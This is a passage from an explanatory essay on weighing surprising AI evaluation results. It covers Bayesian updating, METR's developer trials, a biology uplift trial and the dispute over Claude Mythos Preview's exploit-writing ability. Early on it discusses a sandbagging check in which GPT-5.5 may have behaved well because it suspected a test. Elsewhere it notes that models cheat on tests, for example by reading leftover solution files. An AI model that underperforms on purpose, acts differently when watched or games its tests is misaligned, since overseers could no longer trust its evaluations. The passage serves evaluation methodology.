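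The near-perfect scores rule out substantial sandbagging on those questions, because the scores could hardly have been higher. They are much weaker evidence about harder tasks. If a model capable of 40% on a harder test scored 30%, nobody could tell from that score alone whether it had sandbagged.

The 52% figure makes the result less reassuring, though it does not show that GPT-5.5 sandbagged. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave well for that reason, and it might not suspect this in a real test of dangerous capabilities. The contrast with 0% suggests that the incentive itself made the model suspect a test.

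If GPT-5.5 got essentially everything right overall, it also got essentially everything right in the other 48% of samples, where its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test. Its score on those samples is better evidence than the headline result, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

OpenAI, whose model this was, chose to report both halves. Either one alone would have been misleading.

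### When the low result is right: METR's developer trial

A result can still be low after all these checks. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of whether AI tools sped up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

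| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the result was only just distinguishable from no effect but far from every forecast. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up, so their impressions are poor evidence about their productivity.

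METR looked for faults that could have produced the slowdown. Developers had mostly followed the rules about when to use AI. They abandoned tasks at similar rates in both conditions, and their code was of similar quality. The slowdown also persisted under other statistical methods. METR then examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including that the developers knew their own code deeply, the projects were large, and the AI's suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than half of those suggestions. Inexperience with the tools remains a possible factor, since more than half of the developers had not used Cursor before.

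These explanations limit how widely the result applies. Someone new to a small project has less knowledge of it that goes unused when an AI does the work, and may well have saved time by using AI even in early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

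METR did not trust these figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the speed-up.

### No detected effect: the biology trial

In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

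This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helps novices. Only four people out of 77 succeeded in one group and five out of 76 in the other. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI preventing most of the successes or nearly tripling them. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

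Nearly everyone failed the full sequence, so the researchers also looked at the separate tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five. In cell culture, the largest difference, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This interval is for a typical single task, and the 5.2% and 6.6% are for the whole sequence.)

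That interval includes multipliers of both 1 and 2, so the trial established neither that AI helped nor that it made little difference. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below that size. With a threshold of 1.25, for instance, this trial's upper limit of 2.62 would be far too high.

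The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. If AI had multiplied novices' success on a typical task by five, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. This is useful because some fears about AI and biology involved effects that large.

### How quickly such findings go out of date

The novices did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, with the models of that time, so the trial can't show how much a 2026 model helps. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, METR's software horizons would have grown almost threefold in the six months or so before the results appeared, and about elevenfold by October 2026. Help with laboratory work may have improved much more slowly, because a novice's lack of manual skill may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the advice.

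Trials with human participants go out of date faster than benchmark scores, because an evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model in days, while a laboratory trial takes months to recruit for, run and analyse. Anyone who cites such a trial should give the date of the experiment and the models used, since the publication date makes the evidence look newer than it is. Evaluators can also plan the next trial before the current one has finished. Waiting can make the next trial harder to run because, as METR's second trial showed, a comparison group is very hard to find once people refuse to work without AI.

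## Working out how far the result should change a belief

Even careful checking usually leaves some doubt. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model can break into a company's network unaided. The model then passes a test of exactly that, and nobody has found a fault in the test. The evaluator should now think the model is more likely to have this ability, but how much more likely depends mostly on how often a model *without* it would have passed.

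### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds before the result express the prior, which is what the evaluator believed before the test. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a pass, that is

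likelihood ratio = pass rate if the capability is present / pass rate if it is absent

Suppose that 90% of models with the ability would pass the test, and that 10% of models without it would also pass (the false-pass rate). The likelihood ratio is then 9, so a pass raises the odds that the model has the ability from 1/19 to 9/19, which is a rise in probability from 5% to 32%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the ability and 45 of those would pass. The other 950 would lack it, and 95 of those would pass. So only 45 of the 140 models that passed would have the ability.

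Many people expect a much higher figure from a test that is right nine times out of ten. The same thing happens with drug tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives an example in which 3% of a population uses heroin, and a test detects 95% of users but also flags 10% of non-users. A person who tests positive then has only a 23% chance of being a user.

A model can't complete a long attack by luck, so when a model without the ability passes, the cause is usually an artefact such as cheating, a memorized solution or a lenient scorer. The false-pass rate therefore mostly measures how faulty the test is, and it affects the evaluator's belief far more than the rate at which capable models pass. If every capable model passed, instead of 90% of them, the belief would rise only from 32% to 34%. If the false-pass rate fell to 1% instead, the belief would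 rise to 83%.

### Improving the test or repeating it

Reviewing the transcripts can lower the false-pass rate. If reviewers catch nine in ten false passes and clear all the genuine ones, 1% of models without the ability will pass both the test and the review. Alternatively, the evaluator can give the model a second test with the same error rates.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a 5% prior | Belief from a 20% prior |
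|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9 | 32% | 69% |
| One pass, and a clean transcript review | 90 | 83% | 96% |
| Passes on two independent tests | 81 | 81% | 95% |
| Passes on two tests with the same fault | About 9 | About 32% | About 69% |

The review is worth slightly more than the second test, and it may take much less work, since nobody has to write new tasks. Even if the reviewers wrongly rejected one genuine pass in nine, a clean review would still leave the evaluator 81% confident.

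But a review catches only faults that show up in a transcript. Suppose half of the false passes come from memorized answers that leave no trace there. Then the review cuts the false-pass rate only to 5.5%, and the evaluator's belief reaches 46%. To catch memorized answers, the evaluator needs a different check, such as newly written tasks.

Repeating a test adds little evidence if capable and incapable models pass it at similar rates. If 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones pass, five independent passes multiply the odds that a model is capable by only 1.3. For this reason, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint on tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises reports that give only an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, its success provides no evidence about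 whether a model is dangerous.

### When a second test is independent

The two likelihood ratios can be multiplied to get 81 only if a false pass on one test doesn't make a false pass on the other more likely. It does if both tests run in a harness that leaves the solution in a readable file, because a model that found the file once will probably find it again. If 80% of the models that falsely passed the first test would also falsely pass the second, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, which raises the evaluator's belief from 32% to 35%.

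Even a small chance that two tests share a fault weakens the evidence from passing both. If each test still has a 10% false-pass rate, but there is a 1% chance of a fault that would let an incapable model pass both, two passes raise the evaluator's belief to 70% instead of 81%. Adding more tests with the same weakness can't fix this, because the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 100.

Courts have had this problem with DNA evidence. Suppose the chance that an innocent person's DNA matches by coincidence is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 cases. A reported match then multiplies the odds that the DNA is the suspect's by about a thousand, not a billion. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, recall that several experts testified early on that false positives were impossible.

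Kaur defines an independent replication as rerunning the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has therefore run only one trial. This rule works well for checking whether a result came from luck or the operator's skill, but it is too weak for a surprising pass, because a new operator with the same broken scorer will get the same false pass. The second test of a surprising pass should have different tasks, a different scorer and preferably a different harness, ideally from another organisation.

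### When the surprise is a failure

The same formula works for a surprisingly low score, but the important figure is now how often a *capable* model fails. Suppose the evaluator was 95% sure that the model had the ability, and then it failed the test. With the original rates, 10% of capable models fail and 90% of incapable ones do, so the odds that the model has the ability drop from 19:1 to about 2:1. The evaluator should still be 68% sure that it does.

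If poor elicitation makes half of all capable models fail, the same failure lowers the evaluator's belief only to 91%. If better elicitation cuts that share to 1%, the failure lowers the belief to 17%. Work on the harness and the budget therefore makes a failure more informative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

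The weakness is worst for rare behaviour. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would answer 1 in 100 prompts harmfully and an acceptable model 1 in 200, this result lowers an evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

### Choosing the prior

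With a prior of 20%, a single pass raises the probability to 69%, more than double the figure from a prior of 5%. Two evaluators with different priors can therefore agree about everything in the test and still draw different conclusions from the result.

A prior of 20% may reflect uncertainty about which forecast is right. Suppose a slow trend implies a 5% chance that a model released this month has the ability, a fast trend implies 35%, and the evaluator can't tell which trend is right. The average is 20%. An evaluator who considers only the slow trend will start at 5% and need far too much evidence to be convinced.

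Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, so a prior based on such forecasts should give more probability to higher results. But underestimates of mathematics scores are only weak evidence that people also underestimate a model's ability to attack networks.

The evaluator has to choose the prior before seeing the result. If they see a pass, decide that 5% was too low, raise it to 20% and then apply the likelihood ratio, they have counted the pass twice. Lowering the prior because a pass was unwelcome is also a mistake, since it offsets some of the update the pass should produce.

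A prior close to zero makes the test nearly useless. If the evaluator starts at one in a million, a pass raises the probability to nine in a million, and it would take seven independent passes to get past 50%. If there is a 1% chance that all the tests share a fault that produces false passes, no number of passes could raise the probability above about one in 10,000. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Anyone who gives a prior that low should be able to justify such confidence. If no result could persuade them, there is no point in running the test for their benefit.

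### How faults absorb surprising data

In an experiment described in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. She reportedly got 9,410 right out of 37,100, when chance alone would give about 7,420, plus or minus 77. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analyzes the case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, almost anyone would have to conclude that she was telepathic. Unless their prior for telepathy was very small, they would give it a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

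Jaynes did not believe she was telepathic, because there were other explanations for her score. He groups them under "deception", though they include innocent record-keeping mistakes as well as selective reporting, a hidden mirror and fraud. Any of them could have produced the score about as easily as real telepathy, and he already thought each of them more probable than telepathy. Her score was therefore overwhelming evidence against chance, but not evidence for telepathy over deception.

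The worked example has the same structure if the false passes all come from faults.

| Explanation | Before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 5% | 32% |
| It lacks the ability, but a fault lets it pass | 9.5% | 68% |
| It lacks the ability, and the test is sound | 85.5% | 0% |

The pass eliminates the explanation the evaluator had thought by far the most likely. Its probability goes to the other two, and the fault gets the larger share because it started out more probable. A perfect score would not necessarily be better evidence of ability than a bare pass, since a fault can produce one too, perhaps more easily than real ability can. *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* (2012) relays the statistician Persi Diaconis's reasons for doubting telepathy experiments, which include cheating by the subject, a choice of several end points, and gaps between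 the published record and what actually happened. Anyone who reviews AI tests would also be familiar with these problems.

A fault can become the most probable explanation of a result even if it seemed negligible at first. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, another section of the book, Jaynes imagines an inspector drawing parts from a box. The inspector thinks that a sixth of the parts are probably defective, but allows about a 9% chance that a third are, and a one-in-a-million chance that the machine has broken down and 99% are. After seven bad parts in a row, the inspector believes that a third are defective, with odds of 10 to 1. But after 11 in a row, a broken machine is the most probable explanation. An inspector who had never considered a broken machine would have wrongly grown more and more certain that a third of the parts were defective.

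Scepticism of this kind can also lead people to reject the truth. Jaynes notes that educated people in the 18th century dismissed meteorites as folklore, and that they changed their minds only after stones fell at Laigle in 1803. When he and a colleague developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, other researchers did not believe them at first. He thought they would have believed a 50% improvement at once.

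Free software eventually persuaded the doubters by letting them test the method on their own data. A more impressive result from Jaynes would not have persuaded them, because their doubts were about him. According to *I. J. Good corner* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good set a similar standard for telepathy, expecting people to accept such claims if other experimenters could readily repeat the results.

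This also distinguishes reasonable doubt from stubbornness. Someone who suspects a fault should become less suspicious when a good check finds nothing. In the worked example, a clean transcript review reduces the probability of a fault from 68% to 17%. A critic who still puts it at 68% must think the review could not have found the fault, and should be able to say what kind of fault it would miss.

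### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

In 1979, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea back to Laplace and to Hume's essay on miracles.

Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct as a statement about odds. To bring a claim to even odds, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against it, which is 19 for a claim with a 5% prior and 99 for one with a 1% prior. Several ordinary pieces of evidence can together be this strong if they are independent. For example, two independent passes with likelihood ratios of 9 each have a combined ratio of 81. So Sean McMahon, who argues against Sagan that ordinary evidence is enough, may not be contradicting the arithmetic.

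The maxim misleads when "extraordinary" only means that somebody didn't expect the result. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon looked extraordinary compared with the S-curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted, but not with a four-month doubling time. The curve was a poor forecast, and demanding extraordinary evidence because of it would have put the burden of proof on the better-supported view. So a critic who invokes the maxim has to defend the forecast as well as question the result.

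The same applies to low results. Before METR's trial with experienced programmers, every group of forecasters expected AI tools to save time, so the slowdown METR measured was the extraordinary claim. But the forecasts were not strong evidence against it, because they were opinions about something nobody had measured well.

Deming would reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts, such as the claim that a lump of lead will hang in the air when released. He says that being new or unpopular doesn't make a claim extraordinary. This is a useful correction, but he takes it too far. He holds that earlier failures count against a claim only if the circumstances were identical. Every new AI model differs from the last, so by that standard no capability result could be extraordinary, and even the failures of a nearly identical model a month earlier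 would not count against a claim. They should count, but less so the more the models differ.

He also equates extraordinary evidence with an extraordinarily large number of observations. Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses are a good counterexample. Similarly, a thousand runs with a broken scorer are worse evidence than a few runs that an outsider has checked by hand.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

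The inputs in the worked example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often capable models pass. She says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report their scores. The false-pass rate is even harder to get, and she suggests using an upper bound when nobody can estimate it.

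Such a bound can be loose. If an evaluator runs the test on 20 older models that surely lack the ability, and none passes, the false-pass rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 such models. Older models may also be the wrong comparison, because stronger models tend to cheat more. The evaluator can more practically measure the review itself, by planting known cheats among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

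The list of explanations may also be incomplete. Often the model has a weaker or narrower form of the ability, which "present or absent" leaves out. For example, it might be able to break into the simulated network but not one with active defenders. The inspector's broken machine is a reason to reserve some probability for causes nobody has thought of, and to increase it when none of the listed explanations fits the data well.

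People can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. Five news articles and a government briefing about one test are still only one piece of evidence, and an expert who changed their mind because of the score provides no further support for it.

For these reasons it is better to enter ranges than single numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a template with fields for each probability's minimum, maximum and level of confidence in that range. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses experts' estimates to draw a curve relating scores on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, to an attacker's chance of developing and deploying malware. It warns that the curve shows a general trend, not precise probabilities.

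Plausible ranges for the worked example might look like this. Each of the first three rows changes one input and leaves the others at their original values.

| Input | Range | Belief after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2% to 20% | 16% to 69% |
| Pass rate if the capability is present | 80% to 95% | 30% to 33% |
| False-pass rate | 20% to 3% | 19% to 61% |
| All three together | As above | 8% to 89% |

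The last row combines the least favourable values and then the most favourable, so its range is wider than it needs to be. But it reflects the uncertainty better than "32%" does, and the other rows show where further work would help. The evaluator can't improve the prior after seeing the result, and better knowledge of the true pass rate would hardly matter. But if a transcript review cut both ends of the false-pass rate's range tenfold, the last row would become 45% to 99%.

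## How accurate results come to be dismissed

Checking can make a set of results less accurate if evaluators mainly check the scores they doubt. Suppose a system's true score is 50, and faults push half of its test scores up to 60 and the other half down to 40, so the average is still correct. An evaluator who expected 45 is suspicious of the 60s, investigates them, finds the faults and corrects those scores to 50, but leaves the 40s alone because they look about right. The average falls to 45, as the evaluator expected, even though every correction was right.

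If the evaluator catches a share c<sub>high</sub> of the faults that raise scores and a share c<sub>low</sub> of those that lower them, then

average = 50 − 5 × (c<sub>high</sub> − c<sub>low</sub>)

An evaluator who catches only 30% of the faults that raise scores and 30% of those that lower them still gets an average of 50. If they learn to catch 90% of the faults that raise scores but still catch only 30% of the others, the average drops to 47. Running more tests doesn't help, because the same bias affects all of them.

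It is still reasonable to check surprising scores more carefully, since they are more likely to contain a fault. Checking a random sample of the other scores gives an estimate of how many faults remain in the ones left unchecked.

### Judging a study by its conclusion

People also tend to find more faults in a study when they dislike its result. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested this with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method produced which result, so neither side's evidence was better overall.

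Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading the same two studies, both groups said they were surer of their original view. The second finding is weaker because it relies on the students' own reports of how their views changed, and later experiments that measured attitudes directly found much less polarisation.

Scientists also rate research more highly when it agrees with what they already believe. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports an experiment and a survey. In the experiment, science graduate students read background material that led them to hold weak or strong beliefs about fictitious questions, then rated the quality of research reports. They gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with those beliefs, especially when the beliefs were strong. The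 survey found a similar effect when parapsychologists and sceptical scientists rated reports on extrasensory perception. In both studies, the effect was larger for general judgements, such as overall quality of method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly.

Koehler points out that some of this may be defensible. If a study contradicts something well established, that is evidence the study went wrong, as it was with Mrs Stewart's telepathy. The mistake is to count the same belief twice, by marking down a study's method because of its result and then citing the poor method as a further reason to reject the result.

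In a follow-up study, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) largely eliminated the bias by having students ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Telling students to be as objective as possible made little difference. An evaluator who wants to reject a high score because the task set was small can ask whether they would have accepted a low score from the same task set.

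### The ozone hole

The discovery of the ozone hole is a popular example of scientists dismissing accurate data. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. (Dobson units measure the amount of ozone in a column of air.) A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. According to the usual story, NASA missed the hole because its software threw away the low readings as impossible.

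Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, who worked on the satellite data, give a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors, because nobody had reliably observed such low values before, but it did not delete them. In 1984 the NASA team noticed many flagged readings over Antarctica from October 1983. A ground station at the South Pole had mistakenly reported about 300 units for the same period, which made the satellite readings look wrong. The team concluded that the low readings were real and had submitted the finding to a conference when Farman's paper came out.

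NASA's scientists doubted their data for a while but did not discard it. Farman's group also had doubts, so it replaced its ageing instrument, and the new one gave the same low readings. Farman still wondered why NASA, with so much more data, had reported nothing. NASA's silence, which looked like evidence against the ozone hole, was partly due to its own caution. An evaluator who doubts a surprising score because nobody else has reported anything similar can make the same mistake, since other evaluators may be withholding similar scores for the same reason.

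The team could re-examine the low readings in 1984 because the software had not deleted them. Evaluators should likewise keep the runs they exclude and record why they excluded each one.

### The claims about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software first.

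Anthropic claimed large improvements in two abilities, which much of the later argument confused. The first was finding vulnerabilities, or weaknesses in software. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The second was developing exploits, or working attacks that use a known vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS and browser* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times.

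Some commentators went much further than Anthropic's evidence supported. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that the tests were run with sandboxing switched off, a defence that keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. He also argued that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

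In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He suggested that Mythos might be better understood as a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to score higher on a handful of benchmarks. He did not mention the 181 exploits.

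The security expert Bruce Schneier was more careful at first. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he and David Lie said it was unclear how large the advance was and asked how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but that figure didn't show the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. By June, Schneier (2026) was firmer, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true".

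### One experiment, cited by everyone

All three critics relied on the same experiment by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results differed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model with only 5.1 billion active parameters worked out the whole problem, while another called the code robust.

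Newport counted this experiment twice, once as a finding by the head of Hugging Face and once as a separate experiment by Fort. One of his readers pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had been repeating AISLE's result.

The experiment also tested a much easier task than the one Anthropic claimed Mythos had done. Mythos had to search whole codebases, whereas the small models received the faulty function and some explanation of what it did. Fort says clearly that the experiment did not test whether small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

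After publication, someone on X reported that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after it was fixed. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions and published the results. All 18 runs on the vulnerable version reported a vulnerability, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed version. By the likelihood ratio in the previous section, a report from this group of models multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by only 1.5.

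The consequences for a search are severe. If 100 of a program's 10,000 functions were faulty and the models performed this way on all of them, they would report the 100 real faults along with 6,600 false ones. (One of the six models made no false reports in its three runs, so a better choice of model might help a lot.)

The small models did worst on exploits. Mythos had split its FreeBSD attack across 15 requests because it was too long to fit into one. When AISLE described this constraint to the small models, none proposed that solution. Some suggested alternatives, but AISLE did not test them.

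AISLE later tried small models inside a scanner, which is closer to the right comparison. AISLE's *System Over Model* says that one of them could spot a kernel flaw more than 20 years old but could not reliably format its output for the scanner. This supports AISLE's view that the surrounding system matters a lot. AISLE sells such a system, so it has as much reason to play down the model as Anthropic has to praise it.

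### Outside tests of Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided independent evidence the same month. Besides completing the simulated network attack, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. AISI says no model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

The AI Safety Institute reported both what Claude Mythos Preview could do and the limits of its tests, so reporters covering the same evaluation could emphasize either one. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated the report as a warning. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, opened by saying that the jury was still out, because the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

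Mythos produced less impressive results on curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl's development, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the others, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but added that this was only one project and that Mythos might be much better on others.

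Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, which removed the easy flaws. Still, more flaws remained than Mythos's low count suggested. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE claims credit for six of them and says that Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted many new searches.

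The same thing happened in August. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort quotes Stenberg as saying Mythos could find no more flaws in curl, and says AISLE reported six within days. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and it omits the cost of each search. Still, the curl record is good evidence that Mythos doesn't find everything other tools miss.

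### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

Anthropic's follow-up partly answered Schneier's question about false alarms. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic says that 90.6% were valid and that 62.4% were in fact high or critical. Because the reviewers examined only findings with those ratings, the figures don't give the false-alarm rate for everything Mythos flagged.

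The security company VulnCheck doubted a later version of the validity figure, 91.4%. Five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed findings and a larger number that were duplicates or had been withdrawn.

Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers classified five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't even bugs, and the last was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A supporter and a critic could each quote one of those percentages accurately. (Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so these figures may not describe Mythos.)

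The small number of fixes is weaker evidence against Mythos than it seems. Schneier found it weird that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, but curl's maintainers say accurate reports now arrive faster than they can handle them, and other projects may have the same problem. Duplicate reports shouldn't be counted as false alarms either, since two people can find the same real flaw.

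### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

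Epoch AI also found two reasons why people had seen little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos, and the early one was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

Newport's 83.1% came from one of these, CyberGym, in which a model must make a program crash by using a known flaw. Its harder successor, ExploitGym, requires a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The gap between the two models had looked incremental on CyberGym, but it was about tenfold on ExploitGym.

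ExploitGym switched off the usual defences, so its results didn't address Marcus's objection about sandboxing. ExploitBench, which contains 41 past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, kept that engine's sandbox on. Mythos ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, which amounts to taking over a browser tab but not the whole computer. No other model did so in the standard harness, and the best result with another harness was 2.

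Anthropic staff wrote that account and ran the Mythos trials themselves. But academics at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench with the company Bugcrowd, and its authors checked the results and transcripts. Both benchmarks appeared after Mythos, so Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned the model to them. The model could have seen the underlying flaws in training, since all of them were public. In at least one case, though, it carried out an attack using a technique that, as far as one of the benchmark's authors knew, had not been described publicly.

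Epoch AI could not settle how much better Mythos was at *finding* vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so these organisations were probably also searching much harder. If findings grow in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on an older model would also have produced the 262% increase. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with equal budgets.

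Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The evidence so far supports some of the participants' claims more strongly than others.

| Claim | Status after the review |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: a leap in developing exploits | Supported |
| Anthropic: a leap in finding vulnerabilities | Unresolved, because spending rose too |
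| Marcus: the April tests had sandboxing off | Correct, but Mythos later succeeded with the engine's sandbox on |
| Marcus and Newport: only an incremental improvement | Wrong for exploits, possibly right for finding vulnerabilities |
| Newport: perhaps Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks | Unlikely, given the results on new benchmarks |
| Schneier in April: the false-alarm rate is missing | Correct, and only partly answered since |
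| Schneier in June: not better at finding vulnerabilities | Stronger than the evidence allows |
| Fort: small models can recover much of the analysis | Correct when they receive the relevant code |
| Stenberg: no clear advantage over earlier tools in curl | Correct for curl |

The critics' worst mistake was treating missing information as proof that there had been no leap in capability. Their best responses asked for that information instead.

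### Discounting what companies say

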